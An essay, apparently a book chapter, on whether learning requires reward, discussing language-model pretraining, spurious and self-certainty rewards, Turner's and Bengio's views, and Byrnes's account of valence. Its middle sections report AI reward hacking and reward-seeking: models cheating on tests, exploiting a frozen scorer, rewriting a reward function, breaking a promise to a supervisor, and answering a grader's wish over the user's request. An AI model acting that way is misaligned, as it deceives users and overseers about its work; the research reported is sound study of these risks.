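Suppose a story contains the words "the cellar was full of" and the next word is "water". If the program gives "water" a probability of 0.25, the loss is 2 bits, taking logarithms to base 2. If it later gives "water" a probability of 0.5, the loss is 1 bit.

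The program gives every word a score, and a higher score means a higher probability. Reducing the loss pushes the score of "water" up in proportion to 1 − p, here 0.75. It pushes every other word's score down in proportion to that word's own probability, so "boxes", the most probable word at 0.6, gets a push of −0.6. The quantity 1 − p is the state prediction error, which Gläscher's learner used to work out which picture followed which. Its size doesn't depend on whether a flooded cellar is good or bad news.

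Predicting text well takes more than grammar. For example, being able to do a sum helps in predicting the last line of its worked solution. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) began with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model that the Chinese company Alibaba had pretrained with an emphasis on mathematics. Before the researchers gave it any reward, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a standard set of 500 math problems.

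Solving a problem means knowing what to do, and the model seems to have learned this largely by copying. A defender of reward could answer that the people who wrote the solutions had learned from marks and praise, so the model benefited indirectly from their rewards. That is probably true of much of the text, but even then, the model would have acquired the skill without receiving the reward signal itself.

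### Rewriting the loss as a reward

A stronger objection is that the loss is just a reward with a minus sign in front, paid for predicting the word that occurred. To test this, we can build the reward version. The program guesses one word at random, according to its probabilities, and gets 1 if the guess matches the text and 0 if not. Its average reward is p, and reward-based training follows the slope of p:

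slope of p = p × slope of log p

The rewarded guesser therefore moves in the same direction as the predictor, but only p times as fast. When p is 0.001, it learns at a thousandth of the speed, because the predictor is shown the right word every time, while the guesser learns only when it happens to guess that word.

The predictor and the guesser also learn different behavior. If "water" comes next in 60% of such sentences and "boxes" in 40%, the predictor's loss is lowest when it assigns them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The guesser gets the most reward by always saying "water".

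The objector can repair the translation by setting the reward for a correct guess to 1/p instead of 1, where p is the probability the program gave that word. On average, the two programs then learn identically. But this "reward" is small when the program rated the correct word likely and very large when it rated the word nearly impossible, so it measures surprise. Counting that as a reward would make the claim that all learning requires reward true by definition. Researchers do sometimes turn prediction into a real reward. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) lists several such methods, but classes them as reinforcement learning, which ordinary pretraining is not.

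### Eight attempts at one problem

In the second stage, developers often use problems with answers that a computer can check. A common method has the model attempt each problem several times and compares the attempts with one another. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, give the formula for how strongly training should favour an attempt, which is called its advantage:

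advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are correct. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, so the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43.

| | Reward | Reward minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the two correct attempts | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
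| Each of the six wrong attempts | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

Training then makes every token in the two correct attempts more likely and every token in the other six less likely. This is crude because a correct attempt may contain a bad step that did no harm, and that step gets the same advantage as the rest.

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing, like the temporal-difference learner that never reached its goal. A model that had never learned to predict text would almost always fail all eight. With a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens, choosing tokens at random produces a particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁴⁶ attempts. Reward can only select among behaviors the model already produces at least occasionally, and most of those come from pretraining.

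### Rewards that carry no information

If correct rewards teach a model mathematics, meaningless ones should teach it nothing. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five different rewards and measured the improvement on MATH-500:

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the original model gave most often | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
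| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned at random improved Qwen's scores nearly three-quarters as much as correct rewards did. But meaningless rewards mostly failed to improve Meta's Llama and the Allen Institute's OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse. Even Qwen benefited much less from them on a 2025 competition whose questions appeared after the models' training data ended. Correct rewards had a clear advantage on that competition, while the others changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

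Part of the explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B already had a habit of writing Python code. It did so in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to make up the output. It was right 60.9% of the time when it wrote code and 28.0% when it didn't. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code above 90%. Shao and colleagues also got much of the benefit without training, by making each answer begin with a sentence proposing to use Python, which raised accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence cut the score of one small Llama model from 36.8% to 8.2%, because that model had no useful coding habit to bring out.

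It is less clear how random rewards could favour one habit over another, since good and bad attempts are rewarded equally often. Shao and colleagues point to a limit in the training method that stops any update from multiplying a token's probability by more than a fixed factor. If the factor is 1.2, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but one at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Common habits therefore have more room to grow when they happen to be rewarded. In the runs without the limit, the gain either failed to appear or came and went by chance. Chen and colleagues calculate that this effect is too small for a model to learn anything from it, and they found gains from random rewards in Llama models too. They think stronger models benefit because they produce fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded.

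Memorisation may also help explain the gains from training with incorrect or random rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, whereas a Llama model could reconstruct only 3.8%. The test was probably in the Qwen model's training data. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) traced the recall of stored answers to a few middle layers of the network, and could strengthen or weaken it by turning particular neurons up or down. On a benchmark that the model had not memorised, they found only a slight improvement. The model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, so it had perhaps only learned to format its answers properly.

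*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used newly generated arithmetic problems, so memorised answers can't explain its results. The study gave the same reward training to copies of an OLMo model saved at different points in pretraining. With the earliest copies, even correct rewards achieved little. With later copies, correct rewards worked but random rewards still had only a weak effect. With copies from the final phase, when the model was learning from more carefully chosen text, random rewards sometimes also worked.

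Two of these copies each scored 3.5% before any reward. With correct rewards, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other reached 55%. This looks very much like the latent learning of Blodgett's unfed rats, since the second copy had learned something from prediction that its test score didn't show.

Mao and colleagues also trained two copies on the same answers with the same coin tosses, 16 times for each set of answers. The earlier copy started at 2.5% and never finished above 14%, while the later one started at 13.5% and once finished at 80%. But the average gain in that set of runs was only 4.5 points. Someone would have to check the answers to find the run that reached 80%, and choosing it would bring back the information that the coin tosses left out.

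*Checking the Checkers* treats the dispute as open. The explanations may each be right about different models, and all of them attribute most of the improvement to pretraining. But the experiments used fairly small models and a few hundred rounds of training, so they can't show how much longer training with accurate rewards would add. Accurate rewards may do more than bring out old habits. When Shao and colleagues rewarded correct answers, Qwen's use of Python first rose and then fell as the model got better at solving problems in words.

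### Rewarding a model for being sure

A model can also supply its own reward. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used only the model's confidence, in a method they call Intuitor. For a vocabulary of n tokens, they measure confidence at each step as

self-certainty = −(1/n) × Σ log(n × p)

where the sum runs over all the tokens, and then average it over the whole answer. With only four words, a model that gave each a probability of 0.25 would score 0. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 would score 0.43 (using natural logarithms), and 0.97 with three of 0.01 would score 2.08. Intuitor puts this score where the 1 or 0 for a correct answer would go, and leaves the rest of the method alone.

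Zhao and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 7,500 mathematics problems, once with correct answers and once with self-certainty:

| Test | Before | Rewarded for correct answers | Rewarded for confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 67.3% | 82.6% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 | 54.4% | 63.6% | 61.2% |
| Writing code (LiveCodeBench) | 9.3% | 8.5% | 15.3% |
| Predicting what code will output (CRUXEval) | 23.6% | 34.1% | 41.6% |

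On mathematics, the model rewarded for confidence did almost as well as the one rewarded for correct answers. It did better on programming, which neither had been trained on. This method needs no answer key, but it still uses a reward signal. The reward is intrinsic, like those for surprise and progress in the curiosity programs.

The risk is that training will raise the model's confidence without making its answers more accurate, like Peirce's doubter who settles on any answer. Something similar happened when Zhao and colleagues used a frozen copy of the original model as the scorer. After about 100 updates, the model learned to add a second, already solved problem to the end of its answer. This raised its confidence score, but its accuracy collapsed. Training was stable when the scorer was updated along with the model, and Zhao and colleagues concluded that these updates prevented the model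 from exploiting the scorer.

Later experiments suggest that it mostly delays the problem. He and colleagues tested five rewards of this general kind, and in nearly every setting accuracy rose and then fell. Even the most stable runs broke down after roughly 1,000 steps. One of the five rewards whichever answer the model gives most often. If that answer has probability p, the ideal update would change it to

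new p = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its previous behaviour. With β = 1, an answer that the model gives 60% of the time would rise to 80% after one such update and 92% after two. Real updates go only part of the way, but in the same direction. Whether the answer is right appears nowhere in the formula. When He and colleagues trained a model on 25 problems separately, its best answer changed from wrong to right, or from right to wrong, in only three. In the other 22 the model just became surer of what it already thought. (Training on 128 problems or fewer avoided the collapse.)

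In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the same rise and fall with Intuitor itself. In two of their three models, self-certainty rose while accuracy on held-out problems fell to zero. Their fix rewards an answer only if it beats most of the model's other attempts at several levels of confidence, from its most certain tokens to its least certain. On one Qwen model, this raised the average score over 12 tests from 24.0% to 39.2%, compared with 34.5% for Intuitor and 36.1% for training on correct answers. But with a Llama model, training on correct answers still did better.

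So rewarding a model for confidence works as long as its confidence is a good indicator of whether its answers are true. The model learned that connection through prediction, and the reward does little to improve it.

### The case for starting with reward

Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) argue in *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* that prediction is a poor foundation because it teaches shortcuts. A program that reads "5+3=8" and "2+1=3" can reduce its loss by learning that an equals sign follows the second number, without learning to add. They think later reward training can't easily undo such habits, so developers should use reward to teach a model to reason from the beginning.

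Han and colleagues' best evidence comes from Go on a small board. They trained one program by reward alone and another to predict the moves of leading players. The reward-trained program won every game between them. They then gave the imitator reward training too, with a penalty for drifting from its original style, as developers commonly do with language models. The program trained only by reward still won 66% of games when the penalty was light and 92% when it was heavy. But this may be evidence against the penalty more than against imitation. Han and colleagues accept that with no penalty and unlimited training, the two programs could play equally well, but they reply that language models without such a penalty tend to drift into gibberish that scores highly.

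They also asked six language models to do simple tasks, such as sorting five items, in two deliberately awkward programming languages. The models had the full rules and some examples, but averaged only 12% in one language and 29% in the other. In the first language, OpenAI's o1, which had been trained extensively with reward, did far better than the rest. The models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. o1's lead suggests that reward training helps a model apply what it knows in unfamiliar settings, but o1 was also trained first by prediction.

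Mao found that the OLMo copies with more prediction training responded better to reward, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that prediction traps a model. Han and colleagues concede that learning a natural language from scratch by reward is infeasible because there are too many tokens to try, so they propose starting with artificial tasks that use only a few symbols. Their claim is therefore about the best way to learn general reasoning. Even if they were right, it would not follow that learning as such needs reward.

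### Whether reward becomes the goal

Besides any abilities it adds, reward may affect what a model pursues. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), AI researcher Alex Turner argued against the widely held view that a sufficiently clever system trained by reinforcement learning would come to care about the reward number itself.

In Turner's example, someone presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the processes that led up to it, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If the robot later works out what the button does, it still has no obvious reason to seize the button, because thoughts about the button have never come before a reward and been strengthened by it. A robot that cares about tidying might even avoid pressing the button, since doing so would make it care about buttons and stop picking up rubbish. Thorndike's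 cats likewise never acted to get the satisfaction that trained them.

Turner argues that training selects for anything that always accompanies reward as strongly as it selects for getting reward. This is a response to the usual reply that training selects for systems that get a lot of reward. If an agent gets its reward only at the goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours seeking red objects as much as seeking reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but few people make that their aim. Turner calls a system a reward optimiser only if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward.

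Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, was among those who disagreed. According to Turner, Bengio gave a talk that presented trained systems as reward maximisers by default, and he remained unpersuaded after reading the essay. Another reader suggested that the two were discussing different things, since training does search for programs that earn high reward, but this does not settle what those programs pursue when they run. Turner thought Bengio had been talking about what the programs pursue.

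Olli Järviniemi reviewed the essay favourably but later qualified the praise. Järviniemi still agreed that reward doesn't become the goal by definition, but thought various forms of reward-seeking were very likely. Järviniemi's example was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that sometimes cheated to pass a program's automatic tests.

Turner replied to arguments of this kind in December 2025. A model that writes the expected test results into its code has found an unintended way to seem to do the task, Turner argued, but this doesn't show that it cares about the reward number. To show that, one would want to see the model interfere with the reward itself. Turner cited an experiment in which Anthropic nudged Claude in stages towards rewriting its own reward function, and Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

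He also admitted that he had been wrong in 2022 to assume that a system would develop other interests before it had any concept of reward. A language model is trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before it receives any reward. It may therefore already produce thoughts about reward when the second stage begins, and reward could strengthen those thoughts like any others. He considered reward optimisation more likely than he had in 2022, but still predicted that ordinary training would not produce it.

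### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that seeks its grader's approval usually behaves like one that tries to do the task well. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research describe a way to tell the two apart. They define reward-seeking as acting on beliefs about what a grader rewards, and measure it by changing those beliefs and checking whether the model's behaviour changes to match.

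They make two copies of a model and train each on invented articles and textbook pages. For one copy, the documents say that graders reward one way of writing a piece of code (a compact "list comprehension") and that OpenAI's leadership prefers another (a loop). For the other copy, they say the reverse. The researchers then give both copies ordinary programming tasks and calculate

grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader likes them − rate when the grader dislikes them

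If the first copy used comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 points. A model that followed neither authority's preference would have a gap of about 0, and one that followed the leadership's would have a negative gap. The conflict between the grader's preference and someone else's matters because a model told only that graders like comprehensions might treat that as evidence that users like them too.

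Højmark and colleagues applied this to copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at several points during reward training, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training. When they left the grader out and set the other authorities against one another, the gaps stayed small and fairly flat, so the model was not simply becoming more obedient to everyone.

They found the same trend in tests of honesty. In one, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could not finish its task without it. Some copies had read that graders reward finishing by any means while the leadership demands honesty, and others had read the opposite. What the copies had read made little difference to whether an early version of o3 kept its promise, but a large difference for a late version.

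To check the method, the researchers tested it on an open model that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to cheat on its tasks. The average grader gap was 33 points for the ordinary version and 86 for the version trained to cheat. The gap changed much less for a second model, which had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

These results count against part of what Turner expected in 2022. In one evaluation, a user asked a late-stage model for a random odd number, while a stray block of data indicated that the grader wanted even ones. The model reasoned about this and answered 4. That is very close to choosing reward without completing the task. But the mechanism could still be the one Turner described, with reward strengthening thoughts about graders that the model had learned from text. The measurement also doesn't show whether a model values approval for its own sake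 or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to itself. These copies also lacked the safety training that o3's public version had.

Butler and his opponents had no way to run such a test, because eating brings both food and pleasure. Højmark and colleagues could make the two possible objects of a model's behaviour point in opposite directions. They found that the answer changed during training, although reward was shaping the model throughout. The fact that reward caused a tendency therefore doesn't settle what the tendency is aimed at. (Nor does a grader's approval have to feel like anything to the model.)

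The same test would work, in principle, on the woman in the cellar. Suppose her father's praise gave her the habit of looking for causes, and she now learns that he admires people who leave leaks alone. If she keeps looking for the cracked joint, her aim was to find the leak rather than to please him.

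## Whether an AI scientist could investigate without valuing anything

Yoshua Bengio, who disagreed with Turner about what reward training produces, has proposed a "Scientist AI" with no goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that would explain what it observes and answer questions. Bengio and his colleagues want it to have no goals for safety reasons, because they think almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to deceive people and to stop them switching it off.

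On one definition, a goal-directed system prefers one outcome in the world to another, all else being equal. A chess program, for example, prefers winning. A program that learns to classify pictures by plain prediction has no such preference, but it acquires one if its programmer gives one class of picture double weight.

### Theories weighed by length and fit

The Scientist AI would have two main parts. One is a world model, which generates theories about what causes what and weights them by Bayes' rule:

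weight of a theory ∝ 2^(−length in bits) × probability of the data if the theory is true

Suppose one theory of the flooded cellar is that a joint has cracked, which takes 20 bits to state. A second theory adds a blocked drain and takes 23 bits, but makes the observations twice as probable. The first theory's weight is multiplied by 8 relative to the second's because it is 3 bits shorter, then halved because it fits the observations less well, so the first gets a weight of 0.8 and the second gets 0.2.

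The other part, the inference machine, answers questions by averaging the theories' predictions, weighted by each theory's probability. If the first theory gives a 90% chance of water after the next storm and the second gives 40%, the answer is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8. The calculation does not depend on whether a flood is bad.

Real questions involve too many theories to average exactly, so the inference machine would be a neural network that learns to approximate the average. It could train on imaginary cases generated by the world model. Bengio and colleagues compare this to Go, where the rules fit on a page but playing well takes a large network.

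The generator of theories would learn to propose each theory in proportion to its weight, so the short theory would come up four times as often as the long one. An ordinary reward maximiser could learn to propose only the short theory. But the score is still a reward signal, because it changes what the generator will propose next. Bengio and colleagues describe good theories as lying in a "high-reward region". The score doesn't include any effect of telling people the theory, so the Scientist AI might have no preferences about the world and still learn from reward.

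The generator can also miss a good theory, because it only learns the scores of theories it has tried. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a blind person trying to find all the world's mountains with an altimeter. They suggest giving it every theory that human scientists have already proposed. This would help it avoid overlooking those theories but wouldn't guarantee that it finds new ones.

### Choosing experiments, and then not choosing them

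In the 2025 design, another network proposes experiments for people to carry out. To train it, the system repeatedly picks a possible experiment and a theory, then simulates the result as if that theory were true. The network learns from many of these cases to estimate each experiment's information gain, which is the expected drop in the system's uncertainty about the theories. An experiment has no information gain if both theories predict its result equally well.

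Bengio and colleagues call information gain "the reward for choosing an experiment", which makes it an intrinsic reward like those in the curiosity programs. They also warn that a system seeking information might tamper with its source, and that one seeking accurate long-run forecasts might try to make the world more predictable. To avoid this, they propose having the system plan in an imagined world that its own computations cannot affect.

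Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, in 2025 to build the Scientist AI. It started with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million, according to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025). By March 2026 its researchers were describing a system that doesn't look for experiments. If two theories fit the evidence equally well, the system averages them and "rests in that ambiguity" (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, *The Scientist AI*, 2026). This removes the reward for information, but also much of what human scientists do.

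Fornasiere and colleagues describe a system with a generator, which may propose anything, including misleading arguments, and an estimator, which assigns a probability to each claim. Only the estimator has to be neutral. They compare this to a mathematical proof system in which a limited but reliable verifier checks a powerful but untrustworthy prover.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) require the estimator to learn from a fixed set of data that distinguishes "someone wrote that the Earth is flat" from "the Earth is flat". Its training must never depend on the effects of its answers. They call such a predictor disinterested. Their formal test is that if you swap future outcomes that are equally likely given the past, the predictor's answers must swap too.

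In their example, a marker moves left or right along a line, and the published forecast affects which way it goes. A predictor that always steered the marker towards +5 would fail the test, because its mirror image would steer towards −5. One that steered it towards 0 would pass, since 0 is its own mirror image. The test therefore rules out many hidden preferences but not all.

A part called the Explainer suggests statements worth considering, such as the sketch of a proof, and the predictor estimates whether each is true. Any agency that creative thought needs goes into ordinary code outside the predictor, where people can inspect it. The paper gives requirements and a mathematical argument but leaves experimental tests to future work. LawZero says in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that it is now working on versions that can act. Interviewer Rob Wiblin reports that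 Bengio believes the same predictor can become a capable agent and stay safe, while critics doubt that it would work so well in practice or arrive in time.

### Choosing what to think next

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain produces motivation, gives a reason to doubt that the generator can do without values. On his view, thinking is a series of choices about what to think next, so a mind that makes discoveries has to value some thoughts above others. He describes the process in people roughly as follows:

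1. A "thought generator", which is more or less the cortex, produces a thought. What the person sees and knows limits the options. The woman in the cellar can't decide to see a dry floor, but she can think about the drain, the wall or lunch.
2. Hundreds or thousands of "thought assessors" each use the thought to predict one signal, such as a sweet taste or tears.
3. An innate "steering subsystem" in the hypothalamus and brainstem combines these predictions with other information, such as pain and hunger, into one signal for how good the thought is. Byrnes calls this signal valence.
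4. If the valence is high, the thought stays, can control movement and calls up further thoughts. If it is low, the brain drops the thought and the generator tries another.
5. The assessors learn by comparing their predictions with the signals that arrive, and the generator learns to produce thoughts with higher valence.

(Valence more often means the positive or negative quality of an experience. Here it is a control signal, whether or not anyone feels it.)

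Suppose the woman thinks of blaming her neighbour's gutter, then remembers that the gutter is on the dry side of the house. The thought loses its appeal, and she thinks of following the damp along the wall instead. Byrnes thinks the brain has to compare such plans by considering them one at a time, because they use many of the same neurons. He cites a 2007 study by Johnson and Redish, who recorded from rats' brains and found that a rat at a fork in a maze imagines one route and then the other.

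Byrnes argues that learning what to do needs a reward signal, and he counts thinking as one of the things people do. He doesn't extend this claim to all learning. In his account, people learn what the world is like by predicting what they will sense, and reinforcement shapes only the choices that this leaves open.

Like Ainslie's definition of reward, this theory would explain nothing if it simply defined every lasting thought as having high valence. Byrnes avoids this partly by specifying which circuits produce the signal, which implies that damage to them should change what people think about. The patients who could answer questions but had no thoughts of their own roughly fit this prediction, though their damage was in the basal ganglia and may have affected starting thoughts more than valuing them. Byrnes presents the account as his own view, not as settled neuroscience.

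### Thoughts that earn nothing

A thought doesn't put food in a rat's mouth or move a robot closer to its goal, so it isn't obvious why reward would teach anything to think. Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, study this in a simple model. The agent has a place in the world, s, and a thought state, τ. At each step it can act, which may change its place and earn a reward r, or think, which changes only its thought state and earns nothing. The two choices are worth

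acting = r + γV(s′, τ)

thinking = γV(s, τ′)

where s′ and τ′ are the next place and thought state, and V and γ are value and the discount, as before.

In their example, an agent stands on a line of ten places with a goal at the right end. It habitually walks left, away from the goal, in one thought state and right in the other. Suppose it starts in the first state, three steps from the goal, arriving earns 1, and γ is 0.9.

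| | Step right now | Think first |
|---|---|---|
| With the original habits | 0 | 0.73 |
| After enough training | 0.81 | 0.73 |

In Hanna and Corrado's example, one step right achieves nothing at first, because the agent's bad habit takes over again. Thinking uses up a step but brings out the good habit, so it is the better choice. As the agent improves, it learns to walk right in either thought state. Thinking then only delays it, and after ten rounds of improvement it never thinks.

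They prove both halves of this in general. A perfect policy never includes a thought, because the agent could do at once whatever it would have done after thinking. But if training does replace an action with a thought, the new thought state must have a higher value than the old one. (They assume that the world waits while the agent thinks, and that no reward is negative. An agent facing a penalty might otherwise think for ever to put it off.)

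Like grinding coffee beans, a thought can therefore be worth having because it helps achieve a goal. This supports Byrnes, since the thought has value only because the goal does. If the reward at the goal were 0, every number in the table would be 0 and the agent would have no reason to think. But the agent already had the useful habit, and training only taught it when to call on it. Hanna and Corrado report that open language models meet the same condition before any reward training for reasoning.

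The result about perfect policies has little bearing on research. The agent can store the right move for each of ten places, but an open conjecture has no known answer to store.

### Looking for a proof about dominoes

A small puzzle shows where a proof search has to rank its next steps. Cutting two diagonally opposite corner squares off a plain eight-by-eight board leaves 62 squares. Can 31 dominoes cover them, if each domino covers two neighbouring squares?

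Suppose the searcher thinks a covering is as likely as not, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If there is one, trying a layout has a 1% chance of finding it. The searcher could also colour the squares like a chessboard and count each colour. Each domino covers one black square and one white, so unequal numbers would make a covering impossible. If there is no covering, the searcher thinks there is a 50% chance that unequal numbers are the reason.

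Counting the colours then has a 25% chance of settling the question. If the numbers turn out equal, the chance of a covering rises to two-thirds, which leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty. The expected uncertainty afterwards is 0.75 × 0.92 = 0.69 bits, so counting has an expected information gain of 0.31 bits. But the searcher must first think of colouring the board before counting the colours.

| Next thought | Expected information about the answer | Total with the best follow-up |
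|---|---|---|
| Try a layout | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Colour the squares | 0 | 0.31 |
| Work out an unknown digit of π | 0 | 0.005 |

Suppose a program has to work out whether dominoes can cover a chessboard with two opposite corners removed, and it chooses each thought by how much information it expects to gain. A program that looks only one thought ahead will try layouts and never colour the board, while one that looks two thoughts ahead will colour it and count 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. That count proves the covering is impossible, because each domino covers one square of each colour. Calculating an unknown digit of π would give about 3.3 bits, ten times as much as counting the colours, but those bits don't help solve the puzzle. The program can rank thoughts by information only once something has fixed what the information should be about. Here the puzzle does that, so it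 works much like a goal.

Byrnes is therefore right that the search needs a ranking. But the searcher calculated the numbers it ranked thoughts by before thinking those thoughts, so the numbers are not a reward signal, just as the empowerment scores of Ringstrom's agent are not.

Comparing every sequence of thoughts becomes impractical in a long proof. With 20 possible thoughts at each of ten steps, there are about ten trillion sequences. A real searcher needs to learn which thoughts tend to lead to information, and an obvious way is to use the temporal-difference rule with information in place of r. Colouring would then gain value from the count that follows it, and the searcher would be learning from an intrinsic reward. Byrnes describes a similar process in people, in which the brain credits a good result to whatever thought is active when the result comes.

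The robot arm that learned from a single goal suggests a way to avoid reward even here. A program could study records of old searches and learn how often each kind of thought came before a proof. The Scientist AI's predictor could estimate how likely a line of thought is to lead to a proof, since that is a question of fact, and code outside the predictor could pursue the most promising line. The whole system would then act as if it valued proofs, even though the predictor valued nothing. If more computing time would help, a plan to get some would also rank highly. For this reason, Bengio and colleagues want people to check the outside code, and they want the predictor to block answers that it judges likely to cause harm.

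Ranking the thoughts on a list cannot add a new one to it. For the domino puzzle, a program trained to predict text will probably suggest colouring the squares, because the trick is in many puzzle books. An idea that nobody has written down is harder to get this way, since a good predictor may well assign it a low probability.

An ideal version of the predictor would not need any of this, because it would immediately give every provable statement a probability of 1, just as Hanna and Corrado's perfect agent never stops to think. Only a system with limited computing power needs to think and to choose what to use that power for.

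### A disproof in geometry

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). The conjecture is about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a unit square give four such pairs, but four points at the corners of two unit equilateral triangles that share a side give five.

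For large numbers of points, square grids have many pairs exactly one unit apart if the scale is right. In a ten-by-ten grid, 180 pairs are next-door neighbours and 288 are a chess knight's move apart, so shrinking the grid until a knight's move is one unit long gives 108 more unit-distance pairs than placing neighbours one unit apart. Erdős showed that in well-scaled grids, the number of these pairs grows slightly faster than the number of points, and he conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better.

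Checking a disproof doesn't require valuing one thought above another, because each step either follows or doesn't. But trying arrangements at random would be an even less useful way to find one than trying domino layouts, so something in the model or the software around it must have favoured some lines of thought over others. This agrees with Byrnes, but it doesn't show that the preference came from reward.

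Details of the model's training could help to settle this, but the model was internal, so outsiders could not compare copies from before and after reward training, as researchers have done with open models. If it learned first by prediction and then by reward, like OpenAI's earlier o1 and o3, rewards for correct answers may have taught it which thoughts to keep, much as valence does in Byrnes's account. Or they may mainly have brought out ideas it had already learned from prediction. If the model's weights stayed fixed while it worked on the conjecture, no reward signal was training it during the search, however it had been trained before.

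Researchers could run a more direct test with a copy that had learned only by prediction. They could add outside code that repeatedly prompted the copy to predict which line of thought was most likely to lead to a proof, and give the copy as much computing time as the finished model. If the copy found the disproof, Bengio's design would have passed a hard test, and a reward signal would not be necessary even for research of this kind. If it failed, Byrnes might be right, or the prompts might just have been poor.

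## Conscious thinkers without pleasure, and whether learning must be felt

Mill's winter doesn't show what someone would do if they still wanted an answer but expected no enjoyment from it. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, David Chalmers imagines such a being, a philosophical Vulcan, who is conscious and perceives, thinks and acts, but can't feel pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering. She might spend her life trying to advance science because she judged it to be important, though she wouldn't look forward to a discovery or enjoy making one.

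The name comes from *Star Trek*, but Spock wouldn't qualify, because he has some emotions. As far as Chalmers knows, no human being does either. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman, is insensitive to pain and feels little or no fear, anxiety or sadness, but she has plenty of good feelings. People with severe anhedonia come closer to having no good feelings.

A Vulcan lacks more than pleasant sensations. Declan Smithies, in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, describes an injured motorcyclist whose anaesthetic has numbed every sensation but who is still pleased to have survived. A Vulcan couldn't be pleased even in that way. When her experiment works, she notes that it has worked but isn't pleased about it.

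A Vulcan may be impossible, because thinking may always feel slightly good or bad. Joshua Shepherd, in *Sentience, Vulcans, and Zombies*, mentions curiosity, mental effort and the ease with which a thought comes as feelings that run through human thinking, but he doubts that thought has to involve them. Chalmers points out that many ordinary perceptions seem neutral, and that a scale running from bad to good ought to have a middle. That makes a Vulcan conceivable, which is evidence about what inquiry requires in principle, but it doesn't show that a human brain could do science without these feelings.

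### Whether a Vulcan would do anything

Immanuel Kant seems to have thought that rational beings with no faculty of pleasure and displeasure would be indifferent to everything. In a passage from his lectures on metaphysics that Chalmers quotes, he says that however much they knew, they "would cognize all objects without being moved by them". David Hume held that motivation requires passions, though he allowed for cool ones that may involve little feeling.

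Chalmers replies that people do many mundane things that bring them no pleasure. He also cites neuroscientists who separate wanting from liking. If motivation can occur without feeling, he sees no reason in principle why a being incapable of feeling couldn't have it.

Chalmers's argument is weakest where it moves from single acts to a whole life. Someone may feel nothing while renewing a parking permit, but she renews it only because a fine would annoy her. Artificial agents give Chalmers better support. Liu's robot arm, which presumably felt nothing, learned to put a lid on a box using only a goal and a way of comparing possible futures with it. If such a mechanism can make a machine act, Kant would have to explain why it couldn't make a conscious being act.

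The patients with auto-activation deficit look more like the beings Kant described, but a lack of feeling was probably not what kept them still.

Kant therefore seems wrong about behaviour, but his defenders can still say that a Vulcan who goes to the laboratory every morning doesn't really *want* anything.

### Radioman

The philosopher Galen Strawson tied desire to feeling in a 1994 book. On such theories, wanting something involves feeling pleasure or satisfaction at getting it or at the prospect of doing so. Strawson imagined "Aldebaranians", who have beliefs, sensations and inner states that steer them towards apparent goals, but no feelings of pleasure or displeasure. He also imagined "Weather Watchers", who have desires about the weather but no disposition to act on them. If the Weather Watchers have desires and the Aldebaranians don't, then being moved towards something differs from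 desiring it.

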